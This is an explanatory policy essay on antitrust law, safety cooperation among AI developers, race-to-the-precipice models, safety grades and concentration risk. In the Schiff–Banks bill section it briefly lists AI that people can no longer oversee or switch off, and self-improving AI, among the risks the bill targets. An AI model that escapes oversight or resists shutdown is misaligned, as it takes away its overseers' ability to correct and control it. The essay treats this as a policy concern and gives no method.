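The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research ventures and would cover a shared laboratory for testing models well. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the Act is less useful for everyday cooperation, because a researcher who spots a danger wants to call a counterpart at another company that afternoon without first negotiating a contract and notifying the government. Felstead would amend the Act to allow temporary limits on output in response to a specific danger, with a public process for reviewing them.

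Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, or the FTC for an advisory opinion, on a particular plan. The answer often takes months. General guidance would be quicker to consult, but in December 2024 the agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. They have since asked the public for advice on replacing them, and several think tanks suggested that the replacement cover AI safety.

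Informal encouragement from officials does not protect companies from antitrust liability. In 1940, the Supreme Court upheld oil companies' convictions for a scheme to support petrol prices, even though the companies said federal officials had known about it and approved. State lawmakers have urged AI developers to work together, but that does not protect the developers either.

Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies when national defence requires them, and a company that follows an approved agreement has a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that an arrangement less harmful to competition could not achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. It is uncertain whether this power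 could cover a slowdown in AI, and the present administration seems unlikely to try.

A bill now before Congress would create a new defence specifically for AI. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July with two members of the House. Just Security describes its terms. It would protect companies that share information or help one another to deal with six kinds of risk, including:

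- the theft of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran
- help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons
- AI that people can no longer properly oversee or switch off
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates such dangers

The bill would also cover agreements to delay the development or release of a model. Companies would have to tell the Justice Department before they began a joint delay. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address one of the listed risks. The department could still ask a court to stop the delay, including when it was well-meant but likely to make the risk worse.

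The strict requirement that safety be a company's only purpose prevents abuse, but it also leaves companies with some of the uncertainty that the bill is meant to remove. Almost any delay has commercial effects, and a plaintiff who found one email welcoming the savings could argue that the company had a second motive. The bill seems better suited to a delay of a few months to fix a particular fault than to a permanent limit on training.

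None of these American routes would protect a company in Europe, where competition law similarly bans agreements between competitors. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though they had not fixed any prices.

### The argument over an exemption

Supporters of an exemption say uncertainty about the law already prevents useful safety work. According to Just Security, employees of some leading developers often say in private that their lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason they do not cooperate more. The article accepts that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also hold cooperation back. Smaller developers can afford less legal advice. The article is not a neutral source, since it was written by people at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's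 sponsors. The companies aren't neutral either, because blaming the law is more comfortable than admitting any reluctance to help a rival.

The best evidence for their claim comes from distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. American developers say Chinese companies do this to their models on an industrial scale. The American companies would all profit from stopping it, so lack of interest can't explain why they fail to cooperate. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that antitrust concerns had made its members cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it at all. If fear of the law can block profitable cooperation, it probably also blocks some cooperation that would lose the companies money.

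The September lawsuit gives the lawyers another reason to be careful. Even if the companies win, they will have paid to defend themselves against a claim for triple damages that rests largely on public statements.

Law360 reported that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption. The two requests are compatible, because Congress could take years to pass regulation and an exemption could apply in the meantime. But if Congress passed only the exemption, the companies would decide how much safety was enough. Ferguson may be more open to guidance, since he dissented when the agencies withdrew their old guidelines in 2024. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has ruled out supporting an exemption for such powerful companies.

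In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Hanley also co-wrote the Open Markets Institute's proposals for separating cloud computing from AI services.

An agreement to slow down might make the world safer, but critics are suspicious because the companies would have a reason to want it even if it did not. Suppose four developers each plan to spend $10 billion on their next model, mainly to avoid losing customers to the other three. If all four skip that model, each saves $10 billion and keeps roughly the same customers, who go on paying the same price for an older product. If the cap also binds new developers, it protects the four from challengers, which is presumably what the administration means by a moat.

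President Trump has argued nearly the opposite, saying that strong regulation would bankrupt the AI companies and that efforts to limit the technology are part of a conspiracy. Both views could be partly right, since a mild cap might raise the companies' profits and a long halt could ruin developers that have borrowed heavily to build data centres. The outcome would depend heavily on the terms, and the companies have not published any.

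The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that leaving safety to private agreements between the most powerful technology companies would be dangerous. His objection concerns accountability more than subscription prices. It applies less to an agreement that the government supervises and can stop, which is closer to what Amodei asked for and what the Schiff–Banks bill would allow.

*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked antitrust experts in November whether competitors need special protection to coordinate a slowdown. Most of the experts, whom the Chamber did not name, opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One recommended a standards organisation, and another preferred regulation because they thought the developers' incentives were not good enough. A third pointed to the long history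 of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards, as the steel conduit makers did. Only one was clearly open to an exemption, for any explicit coordination.

One contributor saw a problem with relying on the rule of reason at all, because the *Professional Engineers* ruling probably forbids the agencies from weighing safety against competition and they have no expertise in doing so. If they started, they might also come under pressure to weigh other social goals.

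Guidance would be easier to correct than a statute, but it would not have prevented the September lawsuit, because it does not bind private plaintiffs. In 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats, but Congress still thought an exemption was necessary and passed one the following year. That exemption covered sharing information and giving related help, which threaten competition much less than a joint limit on products.

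Sharing test results and adopting most shared standards are probably legal already, so guidance seems sufficient for them. Guidance would help much less with a cap on training, where the legal risk is real and doesn't come only from lawyers' caution.

### Agreements between more companies

A breakup would increase the number of decisions that require an agreement between companies. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that a company cannot conspire with its wholly owned subsidiary. Section 1 of the Sherman Act therefore does not apply if Google decides to give its Gemini researchers less computing power. If a law separated Google's cloud business from Gemini, the same limit might require a contract between two companies.

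That contract would probably be legal. A cloud company and a model developer would be supplier and customer, and courts judge most agreements between suppliers and customers under the rule of reason. Separating cloud computing from models would not immediately add a competitor at the frontier, so a slowdown would still require the same number of developers to agree.

The harder problem would come later, if the remedy worked. Advocates of separation want it to help new developers enter the market, but each successful entrant is another company that would have to agree to a slowdown. If each developer had a 90% chance of agreeing to a cap and decided independently, four developers would all agree about 66% of the time, and eight about 43% of the time. In reality, their decisions would influence one another, and one refusal might lead several others to pull out.

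Eight developers form 28 pairs that might distrust each other, compared with six pairs among four. An inspector would also have more data centres to check, and the newest developers would have the most to lose from a cap that kept every developer at its current position. But competition among eight developers might make each less willing to slow down alone, so a lawful way to slow down together would be more valuable.

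An exemption would let those eight companies negotiate without fear of a lawsuit, but a developer could still refuse if it expected to gain by doing so. A law requiring the cap would bind all developers within its reach without requiring them to agree on anything.

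## How separation would affect safety work

A breakup that adds developers makes a joint slowdown harder to negotiate, and it may also change how carefully each developer works. Opponents of breakups argue that competition pushes developers to cut corners, and that only large companies can afford good security and safety research. Supporters reply that having a few very powerful companies is itself dangerous. No government has broken up an AI firm, so both sides rely heavily on mathematical models and the history of other industries.

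### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. It uses five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, meaning its skill at building AI. Chance decides each team's capability, with every value between 0 and *μ* equally likely.
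- *μ* is therefore the highest possible capability.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another. It also runs from 0 to 1.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, where *c* is the team's capability and *s* is its level of precaution, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

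Precautions can change a team's score by at most 1, while skill can change it by up to *μ*. Skill therefore mostly decides who wins if *μ* is 10, but taking fewer precautions matters more if *μ* is 0.1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Every team then chooses the same *s* and has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ*. But it might have won anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

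*s* = *μ*/(*n* × *e*)

If this value is greater than 1, teams choose total safety. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

The table gives the risk of disaster when *μ* = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas for three levels of knowledge.

| Teams know | High enmity (*e* = 1), two teams | High enmity, five teams | Low enmity (*e* = 0.2), two teams | Low enmity, five teams |
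|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 44% | 54% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 19% | 39% |

The zeros depend on narrow assumptions. With low enmity and no knowledge, five teams is the most that keeps the risk at zero, and a sixth would raise it to 17%. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought the no-knowledge case was fairly realistic, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers publish test scores and study one another's models, so the bottom row is probably more realistic now.

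More teams can also reduce the risk. If each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot (*μ* = 5, *e* = 0.5), the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom wins against four others. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge, and think dividing them would help only in very specific situations.

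Enmity matters at least as much as the number of teams. In every row of the table, five teams with low enmity are safer than two with high enmity. A breakup that left the successor companies on good terms might therefore do less harm than a merger that left two bitter rivals.

The model leaves out much that matters for a real breakup. In it, teams choose their safety level once, the winner takes everything, no customer prefers a safer product, and no regulator can intervene. It also omits money, so it can't be used to judge whether a developer could still afford safety research after losing a rich owner.

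### Later models

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models developers that divide their computing power among serving customers, safety work and research into stronger models. They race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer that gets ahead is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer ruins all of them. Each developer ignores most of the risk that its speed imposes on the others.

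| Developers | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the value of a head start so that three developers would spend half their computing power on research. The table also assumes that an extra developer adds no danger if everyone keeps the same pace. In a variant without that assumption, developers can slow down as rivals join, but the total risk still rises.

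More importantly, each new developer in Gan's race brings its own full supply of chips, whereas a breakup would divide an existing supply. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if artificial general intelligence arrives.

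According to University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, giving each company more resources always speeds up the race, but it reduces the risk when there are few companies and increases it when there are many. A company with few rivals may spend some of the extra resources on safety. Separating a developer from a rich cloud owner could therefore increase the risk in a small industry and reduce it in a crowded one. The turning point is the number of companies at which the AI they are racing to build is no longer worth the risk even to them, and nobody has measured that number.

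Polborn, one of the three economists, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In the model in *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and each additional one makes all of them less reckless. If that is right, splitting one of today's developers would not make the race worse, because several developers are already competing.

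Other models suggest that rivals do not always race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two equally advanced firms both pause while their AI is not too far ahead of what safety research can handle, but race once it is. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can lead firms to release AI too early, but that a firm may also hold back to learn from its rivals' mistakes.

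There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were losing chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. A breakup could leave one successor company behind if another kept most of the staff and chips. But people playing a game have far less at stake than a company does.

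On balance, the models support the worry that more competing developers would reduce safety, though they depend on assumptions that nobody can yet test. The models give much less reason to oppose a separation that leaves the number of developers unchanged.

### Splitting off a cloud or splitting a developer

Separating Gemini from Google's cloud business would not add a frontier developer, at least at first. Splitting OpenAI into two frontier developers would add one, but none of the four proposals for separating the levels of the AI stack calls for that.

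A forced sale of a shareholding is different again, because it moves no staff or servers.

| | Developer leaves its cloud owner | Investor sells its stake | One developer becomes two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing developers | Same at first | Same | One more |
| Funding | Loses the owner's profits | Loses one source of new money | Divided between two rivals |
| Computing power for safety research | Rented instead of owned | Depends on existing contracts | Divided, with some duplication |
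| Security of the models | Shared with an outside supplier | Little change | Two companies to protect |
| Supervision | Contracts and accounts easier to see | Little change | One more company to inspect |

Google can use its search profits to keep funding Gemini if a release is delayed. A separate Gemini company would have to satisfy outside investors or earn more from customers, and either might push it to release models sooner. The breakup of AT&T similarly took away Bell Labs' protected funding. If an investor is forced to sell its stake in a developer, the effect depends on how easily the developer can replace that investor. Anthropic made this point as part of its objection to a sale of Google's stake.

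Requiring an AI developer to rent its chips rather than own them may not put its safety researchers at a greater disadvantage, since they compete with product teams for chips either way. Splitting a developer in two is more likely to hurt safety work, because some safety costs do not shrink with the company. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year, including $500 million on tests and security that it would still need at half the size. After an equal split, each successor would have $5 billion and still need to spend $500 million on tests and security, raising their share of its spending from 5% to 10%. The two companies could share a testing laboratory, which carries fairly little legal risk under existing US antitrust law.

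Extra computing power for safety may also achieve less than hoped while the race continues. In Gan's model with three developers, raising the share of computing power each devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk from 75% to 54%. The risk would fall further if the developers did not respond by racing faster. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it is 4%.

**Security.** A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A company that designs its own chips, data centres and models may be able to protect them as one system. After a separation, Gemini's weights would sit on another company's machines, as Claude's already do, and the two companies would have to agree on who does what during an attack.

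No ownership structure seems enough to protect against the strongest attackers. Anthropic (2026) cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protection against top-priority operations by the most capable attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Such help may matter more for security than who owns the data centre.

Splitting a developer increases the risk of weight theft, because both successors would probably start with copies of the same weights and a thief would need to steal from only one. If each developer had an independent 2% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 4% with two developers and 15% with eight.

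**Supervision.** A regulator can learn more from a contract between two companies than from an informal decision inside one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card by independent experts, found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without its executives' agreement. A separate company would at least have its own board. But the reviewers made a similar complaint about OpenAI, whose leaders can overrule its safety advisory group. Regulators could require both companies to state clearly who can stop a release, without breaking up either company.

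### Safety grades and ownership

The index also allows a rough comparison between independent developers and those that belong to larger groups. Seven experts used evidence up to 3 June 2026 to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, on a scale where 4 is an A.

| Company | Ownership | Score | Overall grade | Existential safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent, with cloud companies as investors | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | B |
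| OpenAI | Independent, with Microsoft as an investor | 2.28 | C | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a larger group | 2.01 | C | D | C− |
| Meta | AI unit of a social media group | 1.32 | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | Independent | 0.88 | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of a larger group | 0.87 | D− | F | D− |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX | 0.65 | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | Grew out of a hedge fund | 0.47 | F | F | F |
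| Mistral | Independent | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The two highest-scoring companies and the lowest-scoring one are all independent. Independent developers average 1.54 and those within larger corporate groups average 1.21, excluding DeepSeek, which could fit either category. If Anthropic is also excluded, the independent average falls to 1.16, below the average for developers within larger groups.

Such a comparison should not depend on one company, and the companies differ in much besides ownership. The top four are all American, three of the other five are Chinese, and their founders disagree about how dangerous AI is. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because founders who care about safety may refuse to sell control. Anthropic's founders kept control when they took money from Amazon and Google.

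The grades also do not measure accidents avoided. The experts relied on published material and a survey, so a company can score better than an equally careful one by disclosing more.

Changes in grades over time do not help much to isolate the effect of ownership either. SpaceX bought xAI between the winter 2025 and summer editions, and xAI's grade fell from a D to an F, but DeepSeek's grade fell just as far without a takeover. A researcher would need many developers, some of which changed owners for reasons unrelated to safety. The studies of AT&T's breakup could compare hundreds of technology fields, but only a handful of companies develop frontier AI.

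### The dropped promises to pause

Anthropic's change to its safety policy is more direct evidence that competition influences safety decisions. The company had promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

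Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a fuller version of the argument. If one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay such a model if it has strong evidence that every competitor with one can show that the risk is contained, and Anthropic's own safeguards are not yet as good.

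Each additional frontier developer makes both conditions harder to meet. Anthropic is less likely to have a clear lead over seven rivals than over three, and a single careless newcomer would prevent the second condition from being met. A remedy that created more frontier developers could therefore make Anthropic less likely to pause under its own policy.

Anthropic had reasons to emphasise its competitors, since blaming them is easier than admitting that a promise had become burdensome. The policy says that the situation Anthropic fears "has not yet arisen". The company also justified the change by saying that tests could not clearly show whether a model had become dangerous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. It revised the policy three more times by the end of May, but in July the Future of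 Life Institute was still urging it to reverse the change.

According to the institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have, like Anthropic, weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Google and Meta have large profits from other businesses, so a rich owner evidently does not protect such a promise from competition. This weakens the safety case for keeping developers inside large groups, but it does not show that separation would help, because Anthropic and OpenAI are independent and did the same.

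### Competition and risk in banking

Economists have studied the effect of competition on safety far more thoroughly in banking than in AI, because banking has thousands of companies and many recorded failures. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) tested whether competition had made American banks more reckless by reducing their charter value, roughly what a bank's future profits are worth to its owners. A bank with little to lose may take more risks, especially when the government insures its depositors.

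Suppose a gamble has an 80% chance of earning a bank's owners $100 million and a 20% chance of destroying the bank. The expected gain is $80 million. If the bank's future profits are worth $1 billion, the expected loss is $200 million and the owners refuse. If competition has reduced those profits to $300 million, the expected loss is only $60 million and they accept.

In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005), Boyd and De Nicoló called the evidence that competition makes banks riskier "mixed" and described an effect in the opposite direction. A bank with little competition charges more for loans. Its borrowers then have to take bigger risks to repay them, so more of them fail and the bank becomes less safe. Both effects may exist. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* cites a 2010 model by Martinez-Miera and Repullo in which competition makes banks safer up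 to a point, then riskier.

More recent evidence favours Keeley. Jiang, Levine and Lin (2023), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, studied changes in competition that the banks had not caused. They found that stronger competition materially increased the banks' risk. Competition cut their profits and pushed them into riskier services.

By this reasoning, Google has more to lose from an AI disaster than a young company with no other business. But the comparison with banks is weaker for the worst disasters. Deposit insurance and limited liability pass some of a failed bank's losses to others, while an AI catastrophe could kill people who never dealt with the developer. Even for the largest company, the profits at stake would be small beside that harm. Boyd and De Nicoló's effect is also hard to apply to AI developers, because they do not lend to their customers.

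Banking is more useful as a guide to remedies. In *Competition, Stability, and Efficiency in the Banking Industry*, Corbae and Levine (2024) also find that competition makes banks more fragile, but conclude that governments can offset this by improving bank governance and limiting how much banks borrow. Borrowing limits make owners risk more of their own money, and work best in well-run banks. A law that separated AI developers from cloud companies could similarly require each developer to meet a security standard and hold money or insurance against the damage it might cause.

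The banking debate also suggests that opposing breakups on safety grounds could make firms less safe. *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (De Nicolo and Boyd, 2003) argued that regulators had encouraged anti-competitive mergers as a cure for instability because they believed there was a trade-off between competition and stability. If concentration made banks riskier, those mergers made the problem worse.

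### Concentration as a danger

Large companies can use their money and contacts to resist safety laws. The reviewers for the safety index advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their public policy positions with their stated safety commitments. A breakup would leave each successor with less money for lobbying, but the successors could lobby together and would have much the same interest in avoiding costly rules.

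Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago that AI companies may support industry-wide rules because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A few large companies might find it easier to agree to ask for such rules, but they might also find it easier to shape them against newcomers.

Another danger is that if most hospitals and banks used the same model, a single hidden fault could affect all of them at once. More developers would help only if their models were really different. Companies that copy one another's methods may copy the same faults. Choi and colleagues also find that a race to release AI too early becomes more likely as technologies become more alike.

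The benefit of having more developers depends on the type of accident. The damage from a fault in a widely used product depends mostly on the size of the largest developer, so splitting that developer limits the damage. But one careless developer is enough to allow the theft of a model that can help make a biological weapon, so splitting a company creates another chance of failure.

Separating cloud computing from model development would do little to reduce shared points of failure in the cloud. Amazon's cloud business would still have 29% of the market under a new owner, and a serious attack on it could still affect several developers. Reducing that risk would take more cloud companies, or customers that spread their work across several.

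A company can also become so important that a government hesitates to punish it. Governments have rescued banks because they feared the harm to everyone else if the banks failed. In the Google search case, the judge let Google keep paying for default placement largely because other companies depended on the payments. The Defense Department defended AT&T partly because it relied on the company's network. Something similar could happen with AI. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. An army that relied on one developer's model might oppose an order to withdraw it, even after a serious fault.

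The usual reply, that no developer is that hard to replace, concerns prices and quality rather than safety. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026), companies stay at the frontier, as measured by quality and price, for only a few months. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) adds that the industry is highly innovative despite having few companies, and that some market power may encourage innovation. One would also expect rapid changes of leader in the kind of race that Armstrong and colleagues feared.

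A company that is easy to replace at the frontier can still be hard for a particular customer to replace. A government department that has built its systems around one model may need months to test another. It could reduce its dependence without a breakup by keeping a second supplier ready.

The Washington national security think tank CNAS (2026) recommends that policymakers define how much concentration is acceptable at each level of the AI stack and clarify when companies may share safety information. Separate limits make sense because the dangers differ between levels. Another cloud company or chipmaker would reduce dependence on a few suppliers without directly adding a competitor at the frontier, although cheaper computing power could still speed up the race.
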